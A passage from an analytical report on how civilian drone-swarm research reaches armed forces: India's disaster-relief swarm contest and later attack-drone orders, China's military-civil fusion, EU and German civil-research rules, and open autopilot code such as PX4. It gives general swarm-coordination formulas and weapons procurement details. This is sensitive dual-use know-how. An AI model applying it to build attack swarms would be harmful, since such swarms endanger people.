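A defender of the field can reply that basic research often comes decades before its use. Reynolds wrote the flocking program in 1986, and combat missions with Swarmer's software began 38 years later, in 2024. By that standard, twenty years without a rescue swarm does not mean the field has failed in its stated purpose. The reply also applies to the coverage formula, which its inventors published as mathematics.

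The reply that deployment takes time is weaker for researchers who say their system is nearly ready, since it could excuse any delay. They could instead name a milestone, such as a fire brigade using the swarm in its own exercises by a certain year. The reply also doesn't explain why rescuers should wait longer than soldiers, who face jamming and an enemy as well as smoke and rubble. A long delay is easier to accept for a theorem than for a contest that requires working drones within a year or two.

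## India's disaster-relief contest and the attack drones that followed

In October 2018 the Indian Air Force invited inventors to build a swarm of 50 drones for disaster relief. Less than five years later it ordered 200 jet-powered attack drones from one of the contest's winners. This is one of the clearest public cases of a customer announcing one purpose and buying for another. It is also easy to follow, because the same air force set the theme, judged the entries and signed the largest known contracts.

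### A relief contest with wartime conditions

The Mehar Baba competition is named after Air Commodore Mehar Singh, an Indian Air Force officer. Nene (2018), in *Indian Air Force Announces Drone Swarm Competition for Humanitarian Aid*, linked the humanitarian theme to India's yearly floods and cyclones, which call for relief in remote areas. The Air Force would choose up to three winners. Each would receive ₹10 lakh (1 million rupees, then about $13,600) and an opportunity to help produce a ₹100 crore (1 billion rupee) order for the Air Force. Because the order was worth a thousand times the prize, anyone who entered for the money was competing mainly for a military contract.

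The contest drew 154 applicants, according to ThePrint's *3 Indian start-ups win IAF swarm drone competition*. The Air Force cut them to 54 and then to 20. It asked each of the 20 to demonstrate ten drones with a range of ten kilometres and make ten drops of medical supplies at Pokhran, a desert test range, and reimbursed each ₹25 lakh. The five finalists had to demonstrate 20 drones with a range of 50 kilometres and make 20 drops of medical or emergency aid, without satellite positioning and in the presence of jammers and "rogue" drones.

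Chandra (2021), in *Indian Air Force Nearing Acquisition Of Indigenous Swarm Drone Technology*, lists further requirements. One operator with a portable control unit had to be able to command up to 50 drones. The drones had to carry one kilogram as far as 100 kilometres and spend up to an hour over an area of interest or a target. Much of this would suit flood relief, since a kilogram of medicine can help many people and one operator costs less than fifty. The humanitarian task was real, since the teams had to deliver aid, but the Air Force tested it under conditions that a relief agency would rarely meet, such as radio jamming and hostile drones.

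### The students from Delhi

One finalist was a team of 65 from Delhi Technological University. Gupta, who led the team, writes in *IAF Mehar Baba Prize Competition* that it built 25 aircraft that could fly to a search area about 50 kilometres away, find survivors, drop supplies to them and return, by day or night. The work took more than 18 months and included over 100 hours of test flights and numerous crashes.

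The aircraft used consensus equations to keep formation and avoid collisions. For the search, Gupta adapted a technique called particle swarm optimisation. In its basic form, each drone at position x with velocity v repeatedly calculates

new velocity = w · v + a · r₁ · (p − x) + b · r₂ · (g − x)

Here p is the most promising place the drone has found, and g is the most promising place any drone in its group has reported. The weights w, a and b set how strongly the drone keeps its course, returns to p or moves toward g. The random numbers r₁ and r₂, redrawn each time, stop the drones from all taking the same path. As in the coverage formula, only what the drones look for depends on the purpose. The Delhi team trained a detector on colour and thermal images of people.

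The team published its navigation controller and its search algorithm. Most of its money came from Adani Defence and Aerospace, which agreed to provide ₹7.5 crore (about $1 million), 30 times what the Air Force had paid each team in the earlier round. Gupta presents the project throughout as search and rescue, and his list of the mission's demands includes flying without satellite positioning but omits the jammers and rogue drones. There is no public evidence that Adani turned the students' software into a weapon. The agreement does show that a rescue project at a civilian university can depend on a defence company for its aircraft.

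### The winners' demonstration

The Air Force announced the winners on 24 October 2021 at Yelahanka, an air base in Bengaluru, where a swarm gave a demonstration of an attack. Deccan Herald attributes the system to Dhaksha Unmanned Systems, a company that had done its research with Anna University in Tamil Nadu. It used three kinds of drone:

- *Baaz*, a 25-kilogram observation aircraft, circled the area and looked for targets with a laser scanner and an infrared sensor.
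- Six *Yodhas*, multicopters of about 20 kilograms, received the coordinates and attacked with one-kilogram bombs.
- Three *Ghataks*, one-way "killer" drones of 1.8 kilograms, went after moving targets that the Yodhas had failed to hit.

The bombs weighed exactly as much as the payload the contest required. A multicopter that can fly to a set of coordinates and release a kilogram of bandages there can already do much of what is needed to bomb a stationary target. Moving targets were harder, which is why the system included the Ghataks. How much the drones swarmed is less clear. The newspaper reports that the Yodhas attacked independently, but not that they exchanged messages or divided the targets among themselves. If Baaz only sent each one a location, the system fits UNIDIR's looser definition of a swarm better than the stricter one.

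Air Chief Marshal V. R. Chaudhari, head of the Air Force, said at the event that the technology had great potential "for the military and civil sectors". Chandra described the swarm as appearing in "a military avatar" and expected the armed forces to use such swarms for relief as well. Helicopters are expensive and often have to fly from distant bases, whereas a unit could keep small drones near a flooded area.

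Accounts differ on the number of winners. ThePrint listed three: Dhaksha for its aircraft, the Delhi students for communications, and NewSpace Research & Technologies, a Bengaluru start-up founded by a former Air Force pilot, for its swarm architecture. Deccan Herald counted four. Chandra names the fourth as Veda Defence Systems, which won an award for innovation in design and later received the largest known order.

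### What the armed forces bought

ThePrint expected at least two of the winners to get contracts for surveillance, attack and electronic-warfare drones. The main publicly known orders for swarming drones are all for aircraft that can attack.

| Date | Buyer | Company | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Army | NewSpace | 100 swarm drones, about ₹100 crore |
| August 2023 | Air Force | Veda | 200 Sureshastra Mk1 attack drones, ₹300 crore |
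| Early 2026 | Air Force | Veda | Longer-range Sureshastra Mk1, ₹300 crore |

NewSpace's swarm combines two models of aircraft and can operate 50 kilometres from its base. Kadidal reports in *Indian Army receives 'swarming' UAVs* that the company completed delivery by 2 March 2023 and that the drones can attack, watch an area or relay communications. ThePrint's *Army gets its first set of offensive swarm drone system, IAF next* cites defence sources who said the drones' targets would include moving armoured columns, artillery positions and infantry bunkers.

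The Sureshastra has even less in common with a relief drone. It is a jet-powered aircraft 3.5 metres long that weighs 90 kilograms and takes off from a catapult. In Majumdar's *IAF procures small loitering munitions*, Veda's managing director says the company designed it for "long-range kamikaze attacks". A group of them can receive data from the ground and coordinate an attack among themselves. The first version flies more than 150 kilometres. The version in the 2026 contract can fly up to 300, according to Majumdar's *Indian Air Force procures longer-range Sureshastra Mk1 loitering munition*, and Veda is testing another with a range of more than 500. Both versions under contract can carry sensors instead of a warhead, but no public account of either contract mentions relief work.

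In an April 2026 statement carried by Aviation Defence Universe (2026), the Air Force credited the competition with orders worth about ₹2,000 crore for the drone industry, or roughly $210 million at that year's exchange rate. The three orders in the table total ₹700 crore, about a third of that, but the statement gives no breakdown, so it is not certain that the Air Force counted all of them. The Indian defence magazine FORCE had earlier reported a figure of more than ₹1,000 crore, which covered orders from "various industries including armed forces", so some of the buyers were probably civilian. It would be wrong to treat the whole ₹2,000 crore as spending on attack swarms.

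### Service in war and in floods

India and Pakistan fought a short conflict in May 2025, which India calls Operation Sindoor. India's government press office, PIB, said that loitering munitions had destroyed Pakistani radar and missile systems. The evidence suggests that these were weapons other than the swarms from the contest. Official sources quoted by DRDO (2025), India's defence research agency, mentioned drones that India and Israel had developed together and that the armed forces had ordered as an emergency purchase in 2021.

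That description fits the SkyStriker, made by an Indian company and Israel's Elbit Systems. Bedi reports in *Indian Army orders locally produced loitering munitions* that the Army ordered 100 of them three days before it ordered the NewSpace swarm. The Air Force used Israeli-built Harops, according to Quwa's *Indian Air Force’s Sureshastra Mk1 Loitering Munition*. Deliveries of the Sureshastra were just beginning that month.

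Loose use of the word "swarm" has made it harder to establish which drones India used. Free Press Journal's *India Used Indigenous ‘Suicide Drones’ In Retaliatory Strikes On Terror Camps* said the weapons were officially called "Low-Cost Miniature Swarm Drones" and were probably SkyStrikers. The defence blog IDRW used the same name for a different weapon, supposedly developed by DRDO with NewSpace and other firms, and claimed that swarms of them had overwhelmed Pakistan's air defences. The blog may have applied the name to the wrong weapon, and no official source or major newspaper seems to have confirmed its claim. SSPC (2025), an Indian research group, noted that month that official sources had not confirmed which systems the forces used.

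The evidence that the Army has the swarms is stronger. In *Indian Drone Ecosystem*, Brigadier Desai (2026) lists swarms from NewSpace and another Indian company, Raphe mPhibr, among the equipment the armed forces hold for surveillance and targeting. Desai is probably well informed, since he served in the Army Design Bureau, which helps bring new technology into the Army. He does not mention the swarms being used in combat.

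No disaster agency appears to have received a swarm from the contest, though Indian rescuers do use drones. NITI Aayog's *Homegrown Drones Power Faster Flood Relief in Chamoli* reports that EndureAir, a start-up from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, surveyed the damage and delivered supplies after a glacier burst caused floods in Chamoli in 2021. Garuda Aerospace says its drones have delivered more than 300 kilograms of relief materials, according to Aviation Defence Universe. Neither company was among the contest's winners.

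In July 2026 the National Disaster Response Force, India's specialist rescue force, issued a tender for 17 drones, one for each of 16 battalions and one for the force's academy (NDRF, 2026). One new drone does not give a battalion a swarm, though several battalions could combine theirs at the same flood. India therefore fits the worldwide pattern in which rescuers have drones but not swarms. The tender clearly supports the premise that the stated purpose often differs from what customers buy.

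### Did the contest lead to the weapons?

The Air Force probably did not use floods as a cover story, though the sequence from relief contest to attack drones can suggest it. The organiser was an air force that offered a production order from the first day, and Nene's report of the launch mentions the "emerging requirements of the Services". The Air Force also flies relief missions, so it had a real use for a relief swarm, even if it then spent its money on something else.

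A more plausible claim is that the contest led to India's attack swarms. *Swarm Drones in India* (Pandey, 2024) credits the contest with making the ₹300 crore order possible, and Quwa reports that the Air Force signed that contract through the competition. Pandey, a retired Air Force officer at an air power think tank, may be inclined to give the service credit, but the two independent accounts agree on the link. The contest is less likely to have supplied the design, because a 90-kilogram jet is very different from a drone that carries one kilogram. Veda's managing director says the Air Force helped the company improve the aircraft to meet its requirements. The contest may mainly have given Veda a relationship with the Air Force.

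NewSpace is a weaker example. The Army signed its contract with NewSpace on 3 September 2021, seven weeks before the contest results, so the company did not need the award to get the order. Kadidal attributes the purchase instead to emergency powers the Army received in 2020 after tension with China in eastern Ladakh. The Army had also shown a 75-drone swarm making simulated attacks in January 2021, before the contest's finalists flew their last trials. But the contest had been running since 2018, and taking part could have helped NewSpace develop or prove its software before the Army placed its order. ThePrint traces India's swarm programme back to the contest.

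Other attack drones were acquired without any visible connection to the contest. Raphe mPhibr is not among the contest's named winners. *Army inducts 450 desi kamikaze drones in largest single batch yet* (Rana, 2026) reports that the Army took delivery of 450 Nagastra-1R attack drones in October 2026, after an emergency order that followed the fighting with Pakistan. These are not necessarily swarms, but the order shows how fast the Army buys when it feels threatened. ThePrint's *India's defence sky gets a solar boost* reports that the Army has bought more than ₹5,000 crore worth of drones from Indian companies since that conflict. This is more than twice the total that the Air Force credits to the contest.

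### Later contests without the relief theme

The contest's disaster theme may not have mattered, even if the contest itself did. A rough comparison is possible because the Air Force kept the contest but changed the theme. The second edition, launched in April 2022, asked for swarms that could find loose debris on runways (Aviation Defence Universe, 2022). It attracted 129 applicants, according to FORCE, about a sixth fewer than the 154 for the first. Most of the interest therefore remained without a humanitarian theme, although the tasks were different and India's drone industry had grown in the meantime, so the true effect of dropping disaster relief could be larger or smaller than this fall.

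The third edition, which opened for registration in April 2026, will be a better test of whether the relief theme helped recruit entrants. Its task is openly military. Entrants must build a swarm that acts as an airborne radar and tracks aircraft "in a contested environment". If companies and universities enter in similar numbers, the relief theme probably did little to recruit them, though it could still have mattered to students. Interviews with the 65 members of the Delhi team might show how many would have joined a project to build a bomber.

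The Air Force now states its military needs plainly elsewhere too. The Tribune's *IAF seeks 800 swarm drone systems for far-away targets* reports that in October 2025 the defence ministry asked companies for 800 swarm munition systems with a range of more than 350 kilometres, saying that swarms "saturate enemy air defence systems". In September 2026 the Air Force published a roadmap of the drone technology it wants, at an event with more than 20 Indian companies and other developers, as Rana (2026) reports in *Explained*. Companies also invest before they have orders. NewSpace, for example, developed the Sheshnag-150, a long-range strike drone that can work in swarms, as a private venture, according to Shephard Media's *Swarm drones and CCAs take flight in India*.

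These companies hardly need a humanitarian reason to take part, since they see a large military market. That market was much smaller in 2018, when a relief contest may have helped the Air Force attract universities and new companies.

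## China and Europe: two ways of joining civilian and military research

India's air force gave a relief theme to a contest that led to weapons orders. The Chinese government has less need for such a theme, because it openly asks universities to serve both the economy and the armed forces. The European Union, by contrast, reserves most of its research money for civil applications. If labelling swarm research as civilian does much to help it reach armed forces, less of it should reach them in China, where the label matters less.

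### Fusion as government policy

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of linking the civilian sector to the military as closely as possible, to strengthen both the economy and the armed forces. President Hu Jintao promoted it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy and personally oversees the commission that runs it. *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, is the fullest account of the universities' part. The US government paid for part of the study, but most of its evidence comes from Chinese universities' and agencies' own websites.

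The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are at the centre of China's effort to join civilian and military research. These universities answer to the ministry in charge of the defence industry. Beihang University in Beijing, one of the seven, spends roughly 60% of its research budget on defence. Harbin Institute of Technology spent 52% in 2018, or almost $300 million. The defence share is also high at some universities elsewhere, such as Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon.

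China differs more in where its students work after graduating. Every year, over 10,000 graduates of the Seven Sons join the defence research sector, just under 30% of those who find jobs. Among new PhDs, the share is as high as half. The state also awards 2,000 defence scholarships a year, which oblige students to work for five years for their sponsor, either a defence conglomerate or the nuclear weapons programme. This is strong evidence that people move from universities to weapon makers. However, the figures cover every kind of engineer, and nobody seems to have counted the swarm specialists among them.

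Military-civil fusion also reaches universities with no military background. By 2019 the defence industry agency, SASTIND, had signed agreements covering 61 universities that belong to other ministries or to provinces. The agency pays for laboratories at these universities and helps their staff join military projects. More than 150 universities hold credentials for classified weapons work.

In China, defence research keeps a civilian label mainly in English. Joske found that many defence laboratories leave the word "defence" out of their official translated names. One type is called simply a "national key laboratory". Between 2007 and 2017 the armed forces also sent more than 2,500 of their scientists to universities abroad, some of them under civilian cover. A foreign professor who gets an email from such a laboratory may not know what it does, though a Chinese engineer who joins it presumably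 does.

Chinese industrial planners also put robots for military use, extreme conditions and emergency rescue into one category, "special-purpose robots", according to Cheung's testimony to a US congressional commission, *The PRC's Robotics Industry*. A subsidy for that category could therefore pay for either a rescue swarm or an attack swarm.

### The swarms that CETC has shown

The best-known Chinese swarm tests come from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in June 2017 that CETC had flown 119 fixed-wing drones together, beating its own record of 67 from the year before. *Countering Swarms* (Bell, 2022) recounts that CETC's research academy launched swarms from ground and airborne launchers in September 2020.

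By 2026 CETC's claim was more about control than numbers. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, describes a state media video in which CETC says one person can direct 96 drones. Its engineers add that the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". Northrop Grumman's operator ran 174 vehicles in 2021, so the number is not remarkable. Working without any signal would be remarkable, but the promotional video does not show how often the drones failed or whether anyone was trying to jam them. Hosford thinks similar claims from China's civilian laboratories make CETC's more credible. That is a fair judgement of what is feasible, but it does not show that CETC used the civilian work.

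University swarm research could have reached China's defence industry through at least one channel. CETC became a supervising agency of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in 2006. It promised to support the university's laboratories and major research projects and to exchange staff, and Joske names it as a main employer of the university's graduates. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, has a defence laboratory for drones that has received over ¥420 million (about $60 million) since 2001. Both arrangements make transfer easy, but no public document appears to trace a particular swarm algorithm through either.

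Smaller firms show military and civilian products together at trade exhibitions. Hosford found radar-absorbing coatings and 100-kilometre data links on offer beside ordinary civilian products. Xuzhou Shuotai Technology advertised a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for small "visual strike" drones. Hosford discusses the module under swarming, but a drone that recognises a target by itself is not coordinating with other drones. Target recognition is one of the capabilities that rescue research does not supply.

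### Ten drones in a bamboo forest

In May 2022 a team from Zhejiang University, which is not one of the Seven Sons, published a paper in *Science Robotics* on small drones that flew as a swarm through dense bamboo. ScienceAlert reported that ten of them found their own way between the branches, and listed conservation mapping and disaster relief as possible uses. *Swarm Robots Buzzing into Reality* (Yu 2022), a Chinese newspaper report, emphasised that the drones had no central command and no prior map.

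The group had set out an earlier version of the method two years before. In the system described by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *EGO-Swarm*, each drone plans a smooth curve through the air and keeps adjusting it to make a total penalty J as small as possible:

J = λₛJₛ + λ_cJ_c + λ_dJ_d + λₜJₜ + λ_wJ_w

The five terms penalise jerky flight, closeness to obstacles, manoeuvres the motors can't manage, lack of progress and closeness to other drones. The weights λ set how much each term counts. Every drone broadcasts its planned curve, so the others can work out where it will be at each moment. The last term is zero while two drones keep the required clearance. If they come closer, it adds up the squared shortfall over the time they are too close.

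The planner counts vertical gaps as smaller than horizontal ones, because the air that one drone pushes down can destabilise another below it. Suppose the required clearance is 1 metre and the planner halves vertical distances. Two drones flying side by side 1.6 metres apart incur no penalty. If one flies 1.6 metres above the other, the gap counts as 0.8 metres, and the penalty grows by 0.2², or 0.04, for every second they stay there.

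Without satellite positioning, the drones' estimates of where they are can drift apart by up to half a metre. Each drone corrects for this by comparing the position a neighbour broadcasts with the neighbour's position as seen by its own depth camera. The calculations run entirely on board in a few milliseconds. In the 2020 paper, three drones flew through a real forest and ten flew in simulation.

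This is more useful to an army than the coverage formula. Software that flies a group of drones through clutter with onboard sensors and an unreliable radio link deals with the same problems that held back the swarms at Fort Campbell. The five penalties are the same whether the drones are looking for a lost walker or a machine-gun post.

The public record of the work looks civilian. China's natural science foundation, a civil agency, funded the 2020 paper, and the team released the code and hardware design "for the reference of the community". Zhou, the lead author of both papers, writes of making robots fly "like a flock of birds" on a personal web page that links to the 2022 paper's code.

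No public source seems to document a military force or weapon maker reusing the Zhejiang software. This is weak evidence that none has, because downloading free code leaves no contract or export licence. The lack of documented reuse also makes the case weak support for the claim that civilian research reaches armed forces. If an army did use the code, the references to conservation and relief would explain that use as little as Betaflight's label explains its military use.

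### What publication counts can show

ASPI also runs a Critical Technology Tracker, which measures each country's share of the most cited 10% of papers in each field. ASPI (2023) used papers from 2018 to 2022. ASPI rates the risk of a monopoly as high when one country has at least eight of the top ten institutions and at least three times the share of the next country. Hypersonic detection, for example, received this rating because China had nine of the top ten institutions and a 73.3% share, 5.2 times the runner-up's 14.1%.

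"Drones, swarming and collaborative robots" moved up to the high-risk group in 2024, with China in the lead, according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*. Under ASPI's rule, this means China's share of the most cited papers was at least three times that of any other country, so no other country could have had more than a quarter of them.

That is a large lead, but the category is mixed, since a collaborative robot may be an arm that works next to people in a factory. Citations measure what other researchers find worth mentioning, and the tracker cannot count secret work. ASPI's staff say in *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (The Strategist, 2025) that the tracker measures research performance, not a country's overall strength in a technology. A citation ranking would probably not have predicted that Ukraine would go furthest in using coordinating drones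 in combat.

The publication counts may show that Chinese engineers have a large store of knowledge to draw on for weapons. But engineers in other countries can read all of these papers too, so a high share of publications also means that China gives away a good deal of swarm research.

### American money and Beihang's co-authors

Republicans on the US House Select Committee on China have looked for leaks in the other direction. Their report *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) identified about 1,400 papers, published between June 2023 and June 2025, that acknowledged Pentagon support and had collaborators in China. Just over half involved a Chinese partner with ties to the defence industry. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), valued the funding at more than $2.5 billion, but that figure counts entire grants, which presumably also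 paid for a great deal of work with no Chinese partner.

Few of the committee's detailed cases concern swarms, and the connection in those is fairly loose. A 2025 paper by researchers at Beihang, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Arizona State and the University of Texas at Austin deals with Markov decision processes, a mathematical model of choices in which each decision changes the odds of what happens next. Its link to swarms is the title of the Navy grant that helped fund it, "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems". Another paper, by researchers at the University of Michigan and Beihang, concerns the search for a moving target, and the committee itself drew the link to drone swarms.

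A third paper is about robot swarms themselves. The committee's description matches *Self-Reconfigurable Hierarchical Frameworks for Formation Control of Robot Swarms* (Zhang, Oğuz and colleagues, 2023) in subject, year, funder and one named co-author. Three of its seven authors work at Beihang and four at the Université Libre de Bruxelles in Belgium. The American contribution was money from the Navy's international research office, and the work also received Chinese and Belgian funding.

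The paper shows how robots can hold a formation without satellite positioning by using the directions to their neighbours. Each robot follows two others above it in a hierarchy. Suppose robot 1 is ten metres west of robot 2, and robot 3 must keep robot 1 to its south-west and robot 2 to its south-east. Only one point fits both directions, five metres north of the midpoint between robots 1 and 2. If those two move to twenty metres apart, robot 3 moves to ten metres north of the midpoint, and the formation doubles in size but keeps its shape. Most of the paper is about how the robots can keep this property, using only local information, when some of them leave or when groups merge or split.

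Zhang and colleagues mention search and rescue as a mission for robot groups, and say they avoid relying on satellite signals so that the robots can work underwater, underground and indoors. Their funding is less clearly civilian. They acknowledge one Chinese grant from the "National Basic Research Program" whose number begins with JCKY, a prefix that other Chinese papers link to a defence basic research programme. If this is the same programme, the English name omits "defence", and a Belgian partner or an American sponsor could not have identified the military connection from the name alone.

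This is a documented but limited transfer. The paper builds on a Belgian idea, a swarm that can switch between central and distributed control, and its lead author works at Beihang, a university that spends most of its research money on defence. This doesn't show that any weapon uses the result. Beihang's military connection was public, since the US government had put the university on its list of restricted export customers in 2001, but it did little to hinder the transfer.

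The universities have said little in public. Texas Scorecard got no response from the University of Texas for *UT Researchers Worked With Chinese Military-Linked Academics*, and Associated Press' *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* included no reply from Texas or Arizona State. Carnegie Science, a research institution criticised over work unrelated to swarms, replied that the research was fundamental, public, unclassified and funded by the National Science Foundation. The Chinese embassy called the report "groundless".

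COGR, an association of American research institutions, relays the stronger objection that a shared paper reveals little about how closely its authors worked together, and that the employers it lists may be out of date by the time of publication. These problems weaken the total of 1,400 more than they weaken the Beihang case, where the first page lists the authors' employers and funders. Even in that case, a reader would need the authors' emails or drafts to find out what they learned from one another.

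In *From Ph.D. to PLA*, the House Select Committee on China has since argued that calling research "fundamental" makes it "more easily exploitable". That is true if the label is why nobody checked the research partners, and the committee gives examples of partners whom nobody seems to have checked. But the label made no difference to the published result, which Beihang's engineers could have read anyway. Checking partners is also evidently hard. In March 2026 the committee's chairman alleged that several recipients of grants meant to protect American research had worked with scholars linked to the Chinese military, according to FDD's *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026).

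### Europe's civil rule

On paper, the EU separates civilian from military research, unlike China's policy of military-civil fusion. The regulation behind Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires projects to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications", and a separate European Defence Fund pays for military research.

Horizon Europe requires projects to have a civil aim, but this rule does not restrict how their results are later used. A team that develops a swarm for forest fires and publishes the code does not break the rule if an arms company adopts it. Defence companies may also take part in projects with a civil aim. Civil aims include policing and border control. Roborder, whose full title describes an "autonomous swarm" of robots for border surveillance, received about €8 million from Horizon 2020, the previous programme, which had the same rule.

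Martins and Küsters (2019), in *Hidden Security*, traced EU research funding for drone projects and argued that formally civil programmes had helped develop technology with security and military value. Boucher's finding that European planners wanted to play down the military connection also supports this argument. But records of grants and participants show who received the money and don't show which results were used in military aircraft, so they support the premise about stated purposes better than the premise about transfer.

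The Commission has been moving away from strict separation. In January 2024 it published a white paper with three options: keep and improve the existing arrangement, drop the exclusive civil focus in selected parts of the next programme, or create a new fund for dual-use research. University associations generally preferred the first. In April 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed letting Horizon's start-up fund back companies with defence products. That July it proposed a programme for 2028 to 2034, worth about €175 billion, that would admit dual-use research more widely. The European Parliament and the member states were negotiating over that proposal in 2026.

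Some national funders were already more open to dual-use research, including the Dutch funder of STEADFAST, the project Longo wrote for. If the EU drops the Horizon rule, more European projects may name both military and civilian users, as STEADFAST does. Sponsors and partners would then know more about the work, but more of the money would go to research with a military aim.

### Germany's civil clauses

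About 70 German universities have a civil clause, a pledge to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986. Its academic senate rejected any part in research with a military use or aim and asked members to refuse research topics and funding that could serve armament. Taken literally, "could serve" would rule out most swarm robotics research, including the formula for covering a flooded district, and much other engineering research. Forge rejected the same loose test when defining dual use.

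In practice, the clauses mainly affect who sponsors research and what its stated aims are. They can also apply to only part of an institution. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a merger of a university and a former nuclear research centre, the civil restriction covers only the research centre's side. Germany's academic culture has not kept out foreign defence money either. In 2013, the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcaster NDR reported that at least 22 German universities and research institutes had received a total of more than $10 million from the Pentagon since 2000.

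Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 turned the campus argument over civil clauses into a national one. Supporters of the clauses say that universities should serve peace and that researchers need protection from pressure to do military work. Opponents reply that a country that relies on its army for protection should not forbid its best engineers to help, and that a blanket ban itself restricts academic freedom. Bavaria went furthest, with a 2024 law that forbids civil clauses and allows the armed forces of Germany and its NATO allies to use research results. Trade unionists, peace groups and academics challenged the law in the state's constitutional court in 2025.

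Both sides may overestimate how much a clause affects the spread of swarms. It can stop a laboratory from building a demonstrator for the army, which matters because most of the remaining work is in building demonstrators, but any army can still read what the laboratory publishes.

### Does open fusion spread capability further?

Joining civilian and military research probably does help swarm research reach military use within one country. In China, some agencies supervise both universities and weapons work, and some graduates must work for a defence company for five years. A European roboticist with a Horizon grant usually has to find a different fund, different partners and sometimes a different employer before doing military work. But China also has an enormous drone industry and a government that has wanted military swarms for a decade, and either could explain CETC's progress without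 any joining of civilian and military research at universities.

A fusion policy's advantage mostly disappears when research spreads between countries. The Zhejiang code is as easy to download in Europe as in Hangzhou, and the PX4 autopilot, which began at a university in Zurich, spread around the world without a fusion policy. Direct ties between states also help research spread, though perhaps not much. The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* describes 15 years of growing Chinese cooperation with Iran on dual-use and emerging technologies, but calls it limited in scale.

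Open military-civil fusion could even slow the spread of research across borders, since it gives foreign universities a reason to refuse a partner. The Beihang paper suggests that for a long time they seldom refused. The most plausible effect of the civilian label is to help a defence laboratory collaborate with foreign researchers who would have hesitated at its full name. This effect is much smaller than bringing swarm research into armies, which China has done while being open about its military purpose.

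Two policy changes could provide a better test than comparing whole countries. SASTIND signed at least 38 of its university agreements in 2016. Those universities can be compared with similar ones that have no agreement. If fusion speeds up transfer, they should have produced more swarm patents with defence companies afterwards and sent more roboticists to them. Bavaria's law allows the same comparison with German states where the clauses remain, but the results will take some years to show.

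## How papers, open code and people move to weapon makers

The clearest traced cases of civilian research reaching weapon makers involve open code, rather than papers or people. Most of that code flies or connects individual machines but does not coordinate them as a group.

### Open code in attack drones

Betaflight runs on a flight controller, the small circuit board that keeps a multi-rotor drone stable by adjusting its motors. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, an overwhelming majority of the drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine rely on open-source software such as Betaflight and ELRS, a long-range radio-control system. Russian developers have modified the software on their first-person-view drones, which has helped Russian units withstand Ukrainian jamming.

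Two opposing armies therefore benefit from the same free program, Betaflight, and neither needed its developers' permission. This is strong evidence that open code reaches weapons, but little evidence that swarm research does, because Betaflight steers one aircraft for one pilot and came out of hobby flying rather than a university swarm laboratory.

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is closer to academic robotics. It gives robot programs a common way to exchange messages, so one laboratory's camera software can work with another's route planner. Righetti and Boulanin describe ROS as originally civilian and cite its military version, ROS-M, as an example of open software that moved into military use. The Army's developers borrowed ROS deliberately. In *ROS-Military* (2018), Towler and Bries called progress towards field-ready autonomous vehicles "disappointingly slow" after decades of military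 investment. They hoped that a shared registry of defence robot software would bring the military the benefits of broad collaboration.

The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes a program built on ROS that records how well a vehicle drives itself. The Army used it on its Robotic Combat Vehicles and required every company at that year's engineering test in Michigan to install it. The Army also published the code for all ROS users, so civilian roboticists could use the Army's work in return. Outside partners can add code directly to the Army Research Laboratory's autonomy software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army program introduces new software for robot autonomy* (2021).

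The exchange is still uneven. According to Robotics 24/7's *DoD Chooses Stratom for Stage II of Modular Autonomy and Robotic Software*, ROS-M let the Pentagon benefit from open development while "maintaining tight control" over the code. The Pentagon also depends on civilian schedules. ROS-M used the first generation of ROS, whose support was due to end in 2025, so the Pentagon hired companies to modernise ROS-M.

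Northrop Grumman's RISE is a clearer case of ROS in a military swarm, though its engineers had to replace the standard messaging software.

### From a student project to swarm strikes

The PX4 autopilot is the best-documented case of civilian university work leading to a military swarm product. It grew out of PIXHAWK, a project Lorenz Meier started in 2009 on a scholarship at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. Within months, 8 to 14 students were working on it each semester, and a university laboratory paid for the hardware, according to PIXHAWK's *Project Information*. In *The Sky’s the Limit for Open-source Drone Tech*, Meier dates PX4 itself to 2011.

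*PIXHAWK* (Meier, Tanskanen and colleagues, 2012) describes a project to build a small drone that could find its way using cameras and an onboard computer. The team released all of the project's hardware and software designs to other researchers, including MAVLink, a message format that lets drones communicate with ground stations and each other. They planned to use it next for swarms that would share the work of mapping.

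Their acknowledgements name two civil funders, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the European Union, whose money came through a swarm project called sFly. *SFly* (Achtelik, Achtelik and colleagues, 2012), which Meier co-wrote, describes the project's demonstration at a simulated disaster. Three drones photographed the site, and a ground station turned the pictures into a three-dimensional model. Software then calculated the best positions for monitoring the rescue and sent the drones there. Finally, the drones searched for victims by picking up signals from radio beacons, though few victims of a real disaster would be wearing one.

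The sFly project's record on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists "security surveillance and law enforcement" alongside search and rescue, but doesn't mention military use.

The biographies at the end of the PIXHAWK paper show a military connection that the acknowledgements leave out. Two of the six authors, Lionel Heng and Gim Hee Lee, had worked at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, and DSO was paying for Heng's doctorate. A count of military funding based only on acknowledgements would miss this scholarship, which also linked the project to a defence laboratory in another country. The biographies can't show what either man later did with what he learned.

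Meier later co-founded Auterion, which now describes itself as a defence software company. He writes that PX4 is at the heart of its work. In September 2025 the company launched Nemyx, software that coordinates attacks by drones from different manufacturers (Auterion, 2025). A drone that already runs Auterion's operating system needs only a software upgrade to join the swarm. Auterion was then shipping more than 33,000 of its Skynode flight computers to Ukraine. All of them could receive the upgrade, but the figure doesn't show how many drones have joined a swarm.

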